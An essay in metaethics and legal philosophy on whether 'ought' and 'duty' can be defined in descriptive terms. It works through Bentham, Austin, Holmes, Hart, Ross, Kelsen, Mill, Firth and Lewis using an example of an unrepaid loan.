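# Reducing Obligation and Other Normative Concepts to Non-Normative Descriptions

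## What it would take to define "ought" in descriptive terms

To reduce normative concepts is to define words such as "ought", "obligation" and "duty" using only words for what people feel, expect, threaten and do. Moral philosophers and legal theorists have both attempted this, and many people in both fields think it hopeless. Suppose Ann borrowed fifty pounds from Bob and promised to return it by Friday. It is now Saturday, and a friend says, "Ann ought to repay Bob." A successful reduction would provide a sentence that means the same thing without using "ought" or any word like it.

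There are several candidate descriptions: Bob will be angry if the money doesn't arrive, most people who heard the story would think less of Ann, and a court would order her to pay. All of these may be true, and they may be a large part of why the friend spoke. It is a separate question whether any of them, or a more complex description of the same kind, gives the meaning of what the friend said.

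### Normative and descriptive sentences

Speakers use normative sentences to say what someone ought to do, or what is permissible, wrong or a reason for something, and not merely what is the case. A fact is descriptive if one can state it without any normative word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* gives the example of someone who thinks "I shouldn't drink another Dr. Pepper", and then "I've had two already". Only the first thought, taken by itself, bears directly on whether to open another can.

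Most people can sort words into normative and descriptive without instruction. They count "good", "wrong" and "reason" as normative, and "pink", "shiny" and "bigger than a bread box" as descriptive. Finding a rule behind this sorting is harder, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* acknowledges, and words like "cruel" and "brave" seem to belong in both categories because they describe conduct and judge it at the same time. The philosopher Frank Jackson proposes counting every doubtful word as normative. This is a good policy for testing definitions of "ought", because it prevents a definition from passing as descriptive when it uses a word that is already partly normative.

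Facts about people's attitudes, expectations and punishments count as descriptive, even when the attitudes are moral. "People here think lying is wrong" contains a normative word, but an anthropologist could write it while believing that lying is fine. Her note would be true or false depending on what the locals think, whether or not lying is wrong. *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics* (Laskowski and Finlay) treats "S believes that lying is wrong" as a use of the concept of wrongness. That seems right, because she needs the concept to say which belief the locals have, but she doesn't apply it to lying. She could also record much the same fact by writing that the locals disapprove of lying and scold liars. *Reductionism in Ethics* (Heathwood 2013) offers "wrong is what people generally disapprove of" as a simple example of putting a moral property into nonmoral words.

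Defining "wrong" as "what people think is wrong" would still be circular, because the word appears in its own definition. The definition needs a term such as "disapprove of" instead, and disapproval must then be explained without saying that it consists in thinking something wrong.

### Replacing a word and replacing a sentence

The familiar kind of definition is explicit. It gives a phrase that can replace a word in a sentence without changing the sentence's meaning, as "unmarried man" can replace "bachelor". Nobody has a descriptive phrase that can replace "ought" as neatly in "Ann ought to repay Bob". But "ought" might still have a contextual definition, which is a rule for replacing whole sentences that contain a word with sentences that don't.

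The standard illustration is the sentence "The present king of France is bald," from Russell's *On Denoting* (1905). France has no king. If the function of the phrase "the present king of France" is to stand for a man, then the sentence is about nobody and should be nonsense, but Russell thought it plainly false. Its denial is also puzzling. The king would be neither on a list of the bald things in the world nor on a list of the things that aren't bald, yet it seems he must be one or the other.

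Russell's answer was that the phrase has no meaning on its own. Only the whole sentence has one, and to find it one rewrites the sentence by a general rule: "the F is G" becomes "one and only one thing is F, and that thing is G". Applied to the king, with K for "is now king of France" and B for "is bald", this gives

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

or, in words, something is now king of France, nothing else is, and that thing is bald. Nothing in the new sentence stands for a king. There is only the predicate "is now king of France", which happens to be true of nobody, so the sentence is false. The puzzle about the denial goes too, because "the king of France is not bald" turns out to have two readings. If it means that one and only one thing is king of France and that thing is not bald, it is false. If it means that it is false that one and only one thing is king of France and bald, it is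 true.

A contextual definition of "ought" would work in the same way. Jeremy Bentham proposed handling the word "duty" like this more than a century before Russell. A crude definition of this kind replaces "x ought to do A" with "if x does not do A, people who learn of it will resent x". The friend's remark becomes "If Ann does not repay Bob, people who learn of it will resent her", and no part of this corresponds to "ought". The rule also keeps two kinds of negation distinct. "It is not the case that Ann ought to repay Bob" becomes a denial that people will resent her for keeping the money, while "Ann ought not to repay Bob" becomes the claim that they will resent her for repaying him.

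But a rule has to cover every sentence in which the word occurs. Logicians call this requirement eliminability, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), it is the distinctive demand of the traditional account of definition. The rule must correctly translate both "If Ann ought to repay Bob, she ought to cancel her holiday" and "Bob wonders whether Ann ought to repay him." The crude rule has trouble with the second sentence, because Bob may know exactly whom people would resent and still wonder whether Ann ought to repay him.

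The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* says that Russell's theory is better described as eliminating phrases like "the king of France" than as defining them, since on his analysis they were never meaningful units. Someone with a working rule for "Ann has an obligation" could likewise say either that obligations exist and consist in facts about resentment, or that there are no obligations, only sentences that appear to mention them.

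### Meaning, property and supervenience

Suppose a philosopher claims that what one ought to do "just is" what fits some description D. The philosopher might mean any of three things, which people often confuse.

He might mean that "ought" and D have the same meaning. This would be a conceptual reduction, which explains what a normative word means using only descriptive words.

A reductionist might instead mean only that "ought" and some descriptive expression D pick out the same property. Water is H2O, but the word "water" doesn't mean "H2O", and people used it competently for centuries before anyone knew of hydrogen. Perhaps "ought" and D are related in the same way, in which case reflecting on the word "ought" would never reveal the connection. Heathwood calls this synthetic reduction, as opposed to analytic reduction, which rests on meaning. He takes identity of property to be the core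 of any reductionist theory, so a philosopher can be a reductionist in his sense while denying that anyone will ever define "ought".

The weakest thing he might mean is supervenience, the claim that no two things can differ normatively unless they also differ descriptively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must weigh the same as the original, so weight supervenes on the arrangement of molecules. Having been painted by El Greco doesn't, because the forger painted the copy. Now suppose Carol matches Ann in every descriptive respect, including her loan, promise and income. Almost every moral philosopher would agree that if Ann ought to repay, Carol ought to as well.

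If two words have the same meaning, they name the same property (provided they name a property at all), and if the properties are the same, each supervenes on the other. Neither inference can simply be reversed. "Water" and "H2O" name the same property but differ in meaning. For supervenience, the usual example is being triangular and being trilateral. Any figure with three angles must have three sides, and vice versa, so two figures can't differ in one respect without differing in the other. Yet some philosophers insist that these are two properties, one concerning angles and the other sides, while others say they are one. Because philosophers still disagree about this, identity can't be inferred from supervenience without further argument.

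Naturalism is the view that normative properties are natural ones, of the kind the sciences study. Non-naturalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* most often uses the term, is the view that moral properties exist but are not identical with natural ones or reducible to them. Cognitivists think that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists think that they are attitudes, plans or prescriptions, so on their view anyone who looks for the description behind "ought" misunderstands what people use the word for. The two groups also disagree about the word "normative". Finlay (2019) points out in *Defining Normativity* that cognitivists tend to call a judgment normative because of what it is about, and non-cognitivists because of what it does in the mind of the person who makes it.

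### The tests

A conceptual reduction must match the extension of "ought", applying to exactly the things to which the word correctly applies, possible as well as actual. "The first president of the United States" fits only George Washington, but someone else might have won the office, so the phrase would fail as a definition of his name. In an example from the literature on naturalism, "the subject of *Principia Ethica*" picks out goodness without using a normative word, because G. E. Moore's 1903 book is about goodness. But Moore could have written a book of that title about something else, so this phrase doesn't define "goodness" either.

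Most of the trouble for descriptive definitions of "ought" comes from possible cases. There could be a village where nobody, including the servants, resents an employer who withholds wages. If the employers there still ought to pay, the crude rule about resentment is wrong, even if no such village ever existed. Philosophers gave up the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief because of similar cases, in which everyone could see that someone had a justified true belief but not knowledge. The method is harder to apply to "ought" because it requires agreement about the case, and a stubborn defender of the rule can reply that the employers in that village have no obligation. Most people will find this reply incredible, but it isn't a contradiction, and much of the argument over particular definitions is about how many such replies one is willing to accept.

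The definition must also contain no hidden normative word. Many philosophers analyse murder as, at least in part, wrongful killing, which is informative but still uses the normative word "wrongful". Laskowski and Finlay point out a less obvious case. On some theories, to use "ought" is to commit oneself rationally to certain patterns of intention, and "rational" seems to be a normative word. Many everyday words can also be used normatively. "People expect Ann to repay" is descriptive if it is a forecast, but if it means that they regard the money as due, the reduction relies on the kind of concept it was supposed to explain. Similarly, an account of "ought" in terms of reasons could be correct and still not be a reduction, because "reason" is itself normative.

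A reduction also has to account for how people use "ought" to advise, to urge and to decide what to do. R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher, made this kind of argument about "good". If "good" meant "something we desire", he argued, nobody could commend a thing by saying "this thing that we desire is good", since that would amount to saying that we desire what we desire. The same problem arises with "ought" in Ann's case. If you tell her that people will resent her, she can treat that as a drawback to weigh against fifty pounds, but if you tell her that she ought to pay and she agrees, she has taken a stand on what to do.

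People can disagree about how much this test demands. Requiring the description to move everyone who accepts it would be too strict, because some people seem to know what they ought to do and not care. A defender of reduction may also say that "ought" is connected with action because Ann, like most people, cares what others think of her, and not because of what the word means. That would be an account of the connection, but it would still need to be assessed.

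A correct definition need not strike competent speakers as obvious. Requiring this would lead to the paradox Laskowski and Finlay describe, in which no analysis could be both correct and informative. Moore's argument against defining "good" relies on some version of this requirement, which is one reason philosophers still disagree about how much the argument proves.

### What a learner might recover

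We can also ask whether someone who has descriptive words but no normative ones could acquire "ought". This might mean any of three things. She might learn the word's extension, so that she sorts cases as other speakers do, judging that Ann ought to repay Bob but that Dan, to whom Bob gave the money as a birthday present, need not. She might learn its role in reasoning, so that she infers from "Ann ought to repay Bob" that it is not permissible for Ann to keep the money. Or she might learn to use it to guide action, and begin to decide what to do, and advise others, by asking what she or they ought to do.

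These match fairly closely the kinds of commonplace Jackson uses to build his account of moral words. According to Laskowski and Finlay, some commonplaces lead from observable facts to a moral word (inflicting suffering for fun is wrong), while others connect moral words with one another or with responses such as aversion.

A learner could have one of these without the rest. An anthropologist might predict perfectly which acts the locals will call taboo but never base her own decisions on a taboo. A logic student could master the inferences for an invented word that behaves like "ought" without knowing which acts it applies to. Laskowski and Finlay give a trickier case of a person who is psychologically incapable of disapproval or blame and who thinks that lying is not wrong. She appears to be using the concept of wrongness, though she cannot have the attitude that some philosophers identify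 with having that concept.

If "ought" had a correct descriptive definition, we could give it to the learner, and she could use it to sort the cases, at least when she knew enough of the facts. But her being able to sort them wouldn't show that there is such a definition. People learn "game" from football and chess and go on to apply it to new cases, though there may be no feature that all games share. In the same way, a learner might come to tell debts from gifts as reliably as Ann's friend does, even if there is no definition to learn.

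## Defining legal duty by sanctions, predictions and official practice

Legal duty looks like the easiest kind of duty to reduce to a description, because one can describe legislators, courts and bailiffs without saying that anybody ought to do anything. For example, if Ann keeps Bob's fifty pounds, Bob can sue her, and a court will then impose a sanction on her. In 1776 Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, thought he had found such a description of legal duty.

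### Bentham's translation of whole sentences

Bentham explained his method of definition in a footnote to *A Fragment on Government*. He argued that not all abstract words can be defined in the usual way, by naming a wider class and then the feature that distinguishes the thing within it. A triangle can be defined this way as a plane figure with three straight sides. Fortitude is a virtue and a virtue is a disposition, but a disposition can't be defined this way because it belongs to no wider class. Writers who try anyway give circular definitions, such as defining a power as a right and a right as a power. Bentham thought this was like trying to define "because" by finishing the sentence "a because is a ...".

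His alternative, which he called paraphrasis, was a contextual definition in which the words of the new sentence stand for simpler ideas. Take "Ann has a duty to repay Bob", meaning a legal duty (Bentham said "political"). For Bentham this means that Bob, or someone else, has a right to have Ann made to repay. That in turn means that Ann is liable to punishment, according to law and at Bob's request, if she does not repay. Punishment is pain that comes to a person on account of an act and from a definite source, and pain is a simple idea, which nobody needs a lawyer to explain. The translation therefore ends with something like this:

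Ann is liable, according to law and at Bob's request, to suffer pain for not repaying him.

The method suited Bentham's general view of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, he held that a word that brings nothing perceptible to mind has no meaning unless paraphrasis can supply one.

The definition still contains the phrase "according to law", which Bentham also explained. He held that a law expresses the will of a sovereign, and that the sovereign is whoever a people habitually obeys. Deigh explains in *Rights and the Authority of Law* that earlier theorists had traced a ruler's authority to God or to rights that subjects handed over, whereas Bentham described it without mentioning rights. On Bentham's account, a remark about Ann's legal duty becomes a claim about habits of obedience, somebody's expressed will and a risk of pain, all of which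 seem to be descriptive.

Bentham accepted the odd result that a supreme legislature can have no political duties, because anyone who could lawfully punish it for what it did as a body would be supreme instead. He also recognised religious duties, where God does the punishing, and moral duties, where the pain comes from the community's ill will. He thought that someone who calls an act a duty but means none of these three kinds is only expressing his own pleasure or displeasure. Yet in the same discussion he says that governors *ought* to make the laws known, because this would benefit the community, while declining to call it their duty. So even if his translation works for "duty", he still uses an "ought" that he explains in a completely different way.

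### Austin's commands and Holmes's predictions

Bentham's disciple John Austin published his own version in 1832, in *The province of jurisprudence determined* (Austin, 1995, a modern edition). For Austin, if you express a wish that I do something, and you are able and willing to harm me if I don't, your wish is a command. A polite request can therefore be a command, while a harsh order from someone who can't or won't do any harm is not. I have a duty when I am liable to the harm, which is the sanction. Austin thought that "command", "duty" and "sanction" named a single complex idea, each emphasizing a different part of it. Laws are commands that require a class of acts rather than one particular act, and the laws that lawyers study come from a sovereign.

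How bad does the harm have to be, and how likely? William Paley, an earlier moralist, had said that an obligation requires a violent motive. Austin replied that the size and probability of the harm affect how well a command works, but not whether there is a duty. For that, "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil" is enough. It does have to be an evil, however. Locke and Bentham had counted rewards as sanctions, and Austin refused to, since nobody would say that the offer of a reward obliges me to earn it. He also held that if a legislature declares an act a crime but attaches no penalty, it has given advice and imposed no obligation. (He believed that this didn't arise in England, where the courts supply a penalty if Parliament leaves one out.)

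Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, dropped the sovereign's wish and kept the risk. In "The Path of the Law" (1897) he asked what a bad man wants to know when he consults a lawyer. The bad man cares nothing for ethics but would like to keep his money and stay out of prison, so he wants to know what the courts will do. Holmes concluded that a legal duty is nothing but a prediction that a court will make a person suffer if he does, or fails to do, certain things. Ann's duty to repay Bob becomes:

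If Ann does not repay Bob, a court will make her pay.

Holmes's theory has an advantage over Austin's because it requires only that courts behave predictably, not that anyone commanded the law. Judges developed much of English law over centuries, partly from custom, and it is hard to say whose command it is. Austin called such rules tacit commands because the sovereign could have abolished them and chose not to. But silence expresses a wish only if something in the circumstances distinguishes it from mere inaction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that customary rules generally lack any such feature.

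### Hart's objections

Most legal philosophers now start from H. L. A. Hart's objections. According to Kramer's *H.L.A. Hart* (2018), one of the three questions that organise Hart's main book, *The Concept of Law* (1961), is how far legal requirements resemble a gunman's orders.

Suppose a gunman threatens to shoot Bob unless he hands over his wallet, and Bob hands it over. We would say that Bob was obliged to hand over the wallet, but not that he had an obligation to, or that he would have failed in his duty by running away. Yet the case meets Austin's conditions for a duty, because the gunman has expressed a wish and has the power and purpose to harm Bob if he disregards it. Austin uses "bound or obliged" and "under a duty" interchangeably, but Hart thought that being obliged to do something was quite different from having a duty to do it. Saying that Bob was obliged to hand over the wallet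 describes his beliefs and motives, because it means that he complied to avoid the harm he expected. But someone called up by the army has an obligation to report even if he rightly believes that nobody will come looking for him, and even if he never goes.

Austin defines duty in terms of commands as such, whoever gives them, so his definition covers the gunman's order. A defender of Austin can reply that the gunman is no sovereign and that his order isn't general. These differences do distinguish robbery from law, but it is hard to see how sovereignty or generality would create an obligation. If the gunman issued standing orders to a million people and they habitually obeyed, they would all be obliged to pay him regularly, but it still wouldn't follow that they had an obligation to.

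Hart's next case is the offender who is certain to escape. Suppose Ann takes the fifty pounds to a country where no court can reach her, or bribes every official who might act. Bob's lawyer tells him, "She has a legal duty to repay you, but there is no chance that anyone will make her." This statement makes sense. If having a duty meant being likely to suffer harm, the lawyer would have contradicted himself. Austin's very low threshold doesn't remove the contradiction, because the chance of harm is zero.

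Bentham's wording suggests a reply, because he wrote that a person with a duty is "liable" to punishment, and one can be liable to a fine that nobody will ever collect. But "liable" then means that officials would be entitled to punish her, or should, rather than that they are likely to. Much of the sanction theory's appeal seems to come from this ambiguity. As a forecast, "liable to punishment" is descriptive, but it gives the wrong answer about Ann abroad. It gives the right answer if it means that officials may or should punish her, but that claim is normative. A better forecast is conditional, saying that a court would make Ann pay if she were before it and nobody had bribed it. Perhaps with enough conditions it would match every case, but the obvious way to choose them is to ask when courts do what they are supposed to do.

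Holmes's account of duty as a forecast of what courts will do doesn't fit how judges reason. A judge who orders Ann to repay a loan will give as her reason that Ann had a duty to repay it and did not. If Holmes is right, the judge's reason is that courts were going to order Ann to pay, which doesn't justify the order. When the judge is unsure what Ann's duty is, she doesn't settle the question by forecasting her own behaviour, and if she sits in the highest court, there is no higher court to forecast. Hart argued more generally that when people have a rule, they treat a breach of it as a justification for criticism or punishment, as well as a sign that criticism or punishment will follow. Holmes could answer that he was writing for lawyers whose clients want forecasts. Forecasts are suitable for advising clients, but they don't tell us what the judge means by "duty", and they are largely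 forecasts of what she will decide about it.

Hart had a further complaint, about how people acquire legal duties. Ann has hers because she and Bob made an agreement, which the law gives them the power to do. Bentham tried to treat all such powers as shares in the sovereign's power to command. Hart (1972), in *Bentham on Legal Powers*, greatly admired the attempt and thought it worked for a parent giving orders to a child, but argued that it was a mistake to extend it to every case. People who make contracts or convey land do not seem to be commanding or threatening anyone.

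### Rights, rules and the internal point of view

Hart rejected Bentham's conclusion but kept the method. In his 1953 inaugural lecture, he repeated Bentham's warning against taking words like "right" and "duty" out of their sentences and asking what they stand for. Waluchow, in *Lessons from Hart*, stresses a second piece of advice from the lecture, to notice who is speaking. A judge who says "Smith has a right to be paid £10" when deciding a case is giving a ruling. Outside court, someone might use the same words to make a claim, or Smith's debtor might use them to admit that he owes the money.

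Hart's explanation of "a right" accordingly covers both when the sentence is true and what people use it for. "X has a right" is true if there is a legal system, if under its rules some other person Y is, given what has happened, obliged to do or not to do something, and if this obligation depends on the choice of X or of someone acting for X. Bob has a right to fifty pounds because Ann must repay him under the rules about loans, and because he can choose to hold her to it or let her off. Hart added that the sentence is used to draw a conclusion from the rules in a particular case. Someone who says "Bob has a right to the money" is applying the rules, much as a referee who calls offside is applying the rules of football and not giving a lecture on them. (According to Deigh, Hart later conceded that this analysis doesn't fit every kind of right.)

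This is a contextual definition, like Bentham's, but it relies on obligations and rules where Bentham's relied on pain. Hart has so far only replaced one normative term with others. To avoid normative language altogether, he would still have to explain in non-normative terms what it is for people to have a rule.

Hart answered by comparing rules with habits. Everyone in a town might go to the cinema on Saturday nights, but nobody minds if you stay at home. If there is a rule that men take off their hats in church, their behaviour is just as regular, but people also criticise a man who keeps his hat on and tell him to remove it. They regard this criticism as justified, even when it is directed at them, and express it in words like "ought", "must" and "wrong". Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. An observer who records the behaviour and the criticism without accepting the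 rule speaks from the external point of view.

Some rules also impose obligations. According to Waluchow, Hart gave three marks of such rules: people face serious social pressure to conform, they believe that the rule matters to social life, and following it may require a person to give up something she wants. A legal system rests on the rule of recognition, which officials use to identify valid law. This rule exists because the officials practise it.

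Hart thought of his account as descriptive. Kramer quotes him as saying that it is morally neutral and is not meant to justify anything. A historian could check every item on the list without having any opinion about hats. Kenneth Himma, whose argument Waluchow discusses, concludes that Hart remained quite close to Austin, since on both accounts an obligation gets its force from other people's unpleasant reactions.

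But if that were the whole account, Ronald Dworkin's objection would refute it. Dworkin imagined someone who agrees that her society has a certain practice but finds it "pointless, or silly, or insulting". She may say that it imposes no duty on her. She isn't denying any of the facts in the historian's list, so the claim she rejects cannot be about those facts. Scott Shapiro makes the related point that a practice is a series of events, while a rule is not an event of any kind.

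Waluchow replies that both critics overlook Hart's advice to consider who is speaking. A historian who writes that the villagers had a duty to bare their heads is reporting a practice, but a villager who says "You have a duty to take that off" is not. If asked why, the villager would cite respect for the dead, or whatever else he thinks the rule is good for, rather than the frowning. Waluchow says that from the villager's point of view, the existence of an obligation is never merely a matter of social fact.

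This seems right as a reading of Hart, but it means that he did not provide a descriptive translation of "ought". He described what is going on when a group has a rule, and left the villager's own sentence as normative as before. Even the historian's description raises a difficulty, because she has to report the villagers' belief that their criticism is *justified*. Like the anthropologist writing about lying, she needs the concept of justification to report the belief, even if she doesn't share it. A reductionist would want to describe the same attitude without that concept, say as a readiness to frown at others and to put up with their frowning in return. This may be possible, but a group of people might reliably frown at one another out of nerves, without anyone thinking that anyone had done anything wrong.

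### Ross's "Tû-Tû"

The Scandinavian legal realists, a group of twentieth-century jurists, thought that words like "right" denote nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they concluded that statements about who has which rights are neither true nor false, and compared them to magical incantations or to levers that trigger behaviour in people conditioned to respond. Alf Ross, the Danish member of the group, argued more carefully and explained why a word that denotes nothing might still be useful.

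Alf Ross's article "Tû-Tû" (published in English in 1957) describes an imaginary tribe whose members believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes *tû-tû*, and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a ceremony of purification. Together, the two beliefs imply that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony, and this makes sense even though there is no such thing as being tû-tû. Ross argued that lawyers talk the same way. They say that if someone makes a loan, a claim comes into being, and that if there is a claim, the debtor shall pay on the day the money falls due. Together, these statements imply that if someone makes a loan, the debtor shall pay on that day, and this can be said without mentioning a claim.

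Why bother with the extra word, then? Ross's answer was that it saves rules. Suppose there are four ways of acquiring a bicycle: buying it, inheriting it, receiving it as a gift, and openly keeping it for long enough. Suppose also that three legal consequences follow. The court shall order anyone who takes the bicycle to return it, the court shall award damages against anyone who wrecks it, and the court shall let the person's creditors have it sold to pay his debts. Without the word "ownership", each way of acquiring the bicycle needs its own rule for each consequence, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 rules. With it, four rules give the conditions under which a person owns the bicycle and three give the consequences of owning it, which makes 4 + 3 = 7. If F stands for a way of acquiring something, C for a consequence and O for ownership, the two sets of rules are

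F₁ → C₁, F₁ → C₂, ... F₄ → C₃ (twelve rules)

F₁ → O, ... F₄ → O, and O → C₁, O → C₂, O → C₃ (seven rules)

The twelve rules can be recovered from the seven by linking them through O, and the seven imply nothing further about what courts shall do. Ten ways of acquiring things and twenty consequences would need 200 rules without O and 30 with it. With two of each there is no saving, and adding O to a single rule about loans only makes it longer. The replacement also works only if every way of acquiring the bicycle has all three consequences. If long possession entitled you to get the bicycle back but not to damages, the seven rules would wrongly give you damages.

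Ross's elimination assumes less than Bentham's, because it doesn't depend on any theory about pain or habits of obedience. But each of the twelve rules is still about what a court *shall* do, so the legal consequences are as normative as before. Ross removed only a noun that linked them to the facts. The facts aren't entirely non-normative either. Buying a bicycle makes it yours only if the seller owned it, so "owned" reappears in the rule's conditions, and removing it means tracing the bicycle back through earlier sellers to someone who acquired it without buying it.

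One could then replace "the court shall order" with "courts will order". Ross did something like this in *On Law and Justice* (1958), where he treated statements about the law in force as predictions of which directives courts will apply. He added that judges apply these directives because they feel bound by them. This makes his theory more plausible than Holmes's, since it explains why the predictions come true, but it doesn't help the judge deciding Ann's case. She may well feel bound to order payment, but if she asks herself whether she is bound, that feeling hardly settles the question.

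### Kelsen's basic norm

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist, thought that all attempts of this sort must fail, because no statement about what people do implies a statement about what they ought to do. He also put sanctions at the centre of legal duty, but with an "ought" attached. Ann has a legal duty to repay Bob if an official ought to apply a sanction when she doesn't. This deals with Ann's flight abroad, since it can be true that an official ought to seize her property even though none of them can find it. (Hart objected that Kelsen had to treat rules conferring legal powers as mere fragments of directions to officials.)

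The official's "ought" depends on a chain of authorisation. The court's order is valid because a statute authorises it, the statute is valid because a legislature passed it in the way the constitution lays down, and the constitution may be valid because people adopted it under an earlier one. The chain ends at the first constitution. Some people voted for it and others have mostly obeyed it since, but Kelsen did not think that any number of such facts would make it binding. Anyone who treats the resulting laws as valid must be presupposing one more norm, that people ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes. Nobody enacted this basic norm, but in Kelsen's account, as Swaminathan (2017) describes it, every other norm in the system gets its validity from it.

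Hart thought he could do without a basic norm. On his view the chain ends in the rule of recognition, which officials practise rather than enact or presuppose. He and Kelsen seem to be answering different questions. Hart's account explains well which rules officials in England treat as law, and a basic norm adds nothing to it. But the existence of a practice isn't enough to establish what an official ought to do to Ann, and Kelsen is right that this takes a further assumption. He did not show that anyone has to make that assumption. A person who declines to make it will see the courts and the bailiffs as organised force, and Kelsen has no argument to change her mind. So he has shown only that *if* people ought to follow the constitution, the official ought to act against Ann.

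Scholars disagree about what kind of "ought" this is. Swaminathan notes that Ross and his fellow realist Karl Olivecrona took the basic norm to function as an objective moral requirement, and that Joseph Raz later endorsed this reading, which other scholars dispute. On a weaker reading, assuming the basic norm is more like assuming the rules of chess to say what a player must do next.

### From legal duty to moral duty

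If the weaker reading is right, legal duty may be easier to describe than Hart's objections suggest. Swaminathan reads *The Concept of Law* as saying that a statement of legal obligation is about what certain socially practised rules require, like a statement about spelling or etiquette. A lawyer who thinks the law of debt is wicked can still tell Ann that she has a legal duty to repay. His statement is true if officials have a practice of accepting certain rules and those rules, applied to her loan, require payment. The rules contain words like "shall", but he is only reporting them. On this account, the gunman's victims have no legal duty unless officials accept a rule requiring them to pay, and Ann still has one when she is abroad and out of reach.

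Such an account would not work for moral duty. A visiting anthropologist would write, "According to the morality of her village, Ann ought to repay," but Ann's friend meant more than that. In Dworkin's example, a vegetarian says that everyone has a moral obligation not to eat meat, in a society where nearly everybody eats it and there is no rule against it. She may be mistaken, but the lack of a rule doesn't show that she is, as it would if she had said that English law prohibited eating meat. According to Waluchow, Hart accepted the force of this criticism in the postscript to his book, and said that his account applied only to conventional rules, which people accept partly because others do.

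Not all of the sanction theory's failures carry over to morality either. Austin has trouble with tacit commands because his theory needs a sovereign, and a theory of moral duty doesn't need one. The judge's problem is harder to avoid. Bob resents Ann because he thinks she had a duty to repay him and didn't. If her duty consisted in his resentment, his resentment would be part of his reason for resenting her.

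Dworkin and Raz would deny that legal duty can be separated so neatly from moral duty, because both held that the concept of a legal duty has moral import. Deigh reports that Hart examined and rejected this view. Hart took Raz to mean that to say someone has a duty is to say that there is an objective reason for her to act. If Raz is right about this, the lawyer who thinks the law of debt is wicked is telling Ann what follows from a point of view he doesn't share when he tells her about the rules, not that she has a duty. A definition of legal duty would then first need a definition of "reason".

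## Defining moral obligation by people's attitudes and expectations

John Stuart Mill kept Bentham's idea that duty involves punishment. In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that we call an act wrong only if we mean to imply that the person *ought* to be punished for it, whether by the law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. He didn't think that calling an act wrong predicts that anyone will be punished. He also wrote that others may exact a duty from us "as one exacts a debt".

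### The "ought" in Mill's proposal

Mill seems to have meant the connection to run in both directions, so we can write it as a biconditional, a sentence stating that two things are true in exactly the same cases:

It is wrong for Ann to keep Bob's money if and only if she ought to suffer for keeping it, whether from the law, other people's opinion or her own conscience.

This proposal still works when an offender is certain to escape punishment. Ann may be out of everyone's reach and may not even have a conscience, but it can still be true that she ought to suffer for what she did. The proposal also separates duties from other things we would like people to do. Mill pointed out that we may admire people for doing something, and perhaps despise them for not doing it, without thinking they are bound to do it. Ann's friends might think her mean for never lending anyone a book, but they wouldn't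 think anyone could rightly make her lend one.

Mill's description still contains the normative word "ought". His other phrasings, such as "proper objects of punishment", have the same problem. This may not have worried him. *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism* presents the passage as an observation about when Mill's audience calls an act wrong, and such an observation can be correct even if it contains normative words. But a reductionist has to account for "ought to suffer" in non-normative terms.

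The "ought" in Mill's rule that people ought to suffer for acting wrongly can't express another duty of the same kind. Suppose "Ann's neighbours ought to reproach her" means that it would be wrong for them not to. By Mill's rule, they then ought to suffer for keeping quiet, so it would be wrong for some further people not to reproach *them*, and so on without end. Nor can "ought" mean that Ann's suffering would do more good than harm, although Mill was a utilitarian. If Ann were so fragile that even a pang of conscience would make her seriously ill, it might be best if nobody reproached her, including herself, but she would still have acted wrongly. Mill seems to have seen this, because he allowed that there could be good reasons not to exact a duty from someone. He added that the person would still not be "entitled to complain", but "entitled" is another normative word.

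Bentham defined moral duty in terms of the ill will that the community will in fact show toward those who fail to do it. On his account, if nobody in a village minds employers withholding wages, the employers have no moral duty to pay. Later philosophers tried to avoid this result by defining duty in terms of the attitudes people would have under better conditions.

### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth, an American philosopher, gave the best-known version in his 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". For "wrong", it comes to this:

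An act is wrong if and only if any ideal observer would disapprove of it.

Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. His knowledge can't include which acts are wrong, because that would make the definition circular. He is also "omnipercipient", able to imagine all the non-ethical facts at once, as vividly as if he were seeing them. He is disinterested, having no stake in any particular person's success, and dispassionate, feeling no anger or affection towards anyone in particular. He is consistent and otherwise a normal human being.

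In the village example, the villagers don't mind an employer keeping the wages, but they may never have thought about what the servants' children eat, and some of them are employers themselves. The ideal observer knows what the employer promised, can imagine the children's hunger as vividly as the employer's pleasure in the money, and doesn't employ anyone. If he would disapprove of keeping the wages, the employers who do so act wrongly, whatever the villagers think. No such observer needs to exist for this to be true, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

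Firth's theory is much better than the rule about resentment, but most of the traits on his list don't explain why the observer would disapprove. Someone could know everything about hunger, imagine it perfectly, favour nobody and still be consistently indifferent to it. Firth excludes this person by requiring the observer to be normal, so his theory depends heavily on what normal people are like.

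### Lewis on what we would value

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, started from a similar biconditional: a thing in the right category is a value just in case we would tend to value it if conditions were ideal. He then asked what valuing is, which things belong to the category, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what kind of necessity, if any, the biconditional has. His answer about valuing was that it is desiring to desire. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't, in which case she doesn't value smoking. The ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, in which we imagine as thoroughly as possible what it would be like for the thing to come about. With these answers filled in:

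X is a value if and only if we would be disposed, under full imaginative acquaintance with X, to desire to desire X.

Suppose X is servants' getting the wages that their employers promised. We imagine in detail what life in the village would be like, for a servant and for an employer, if the servants were paid. If we would then want to be people who want the servants paid, their being paid is a value. After imagining this, an employer might still want to keep the money but wish that he didn't want to.

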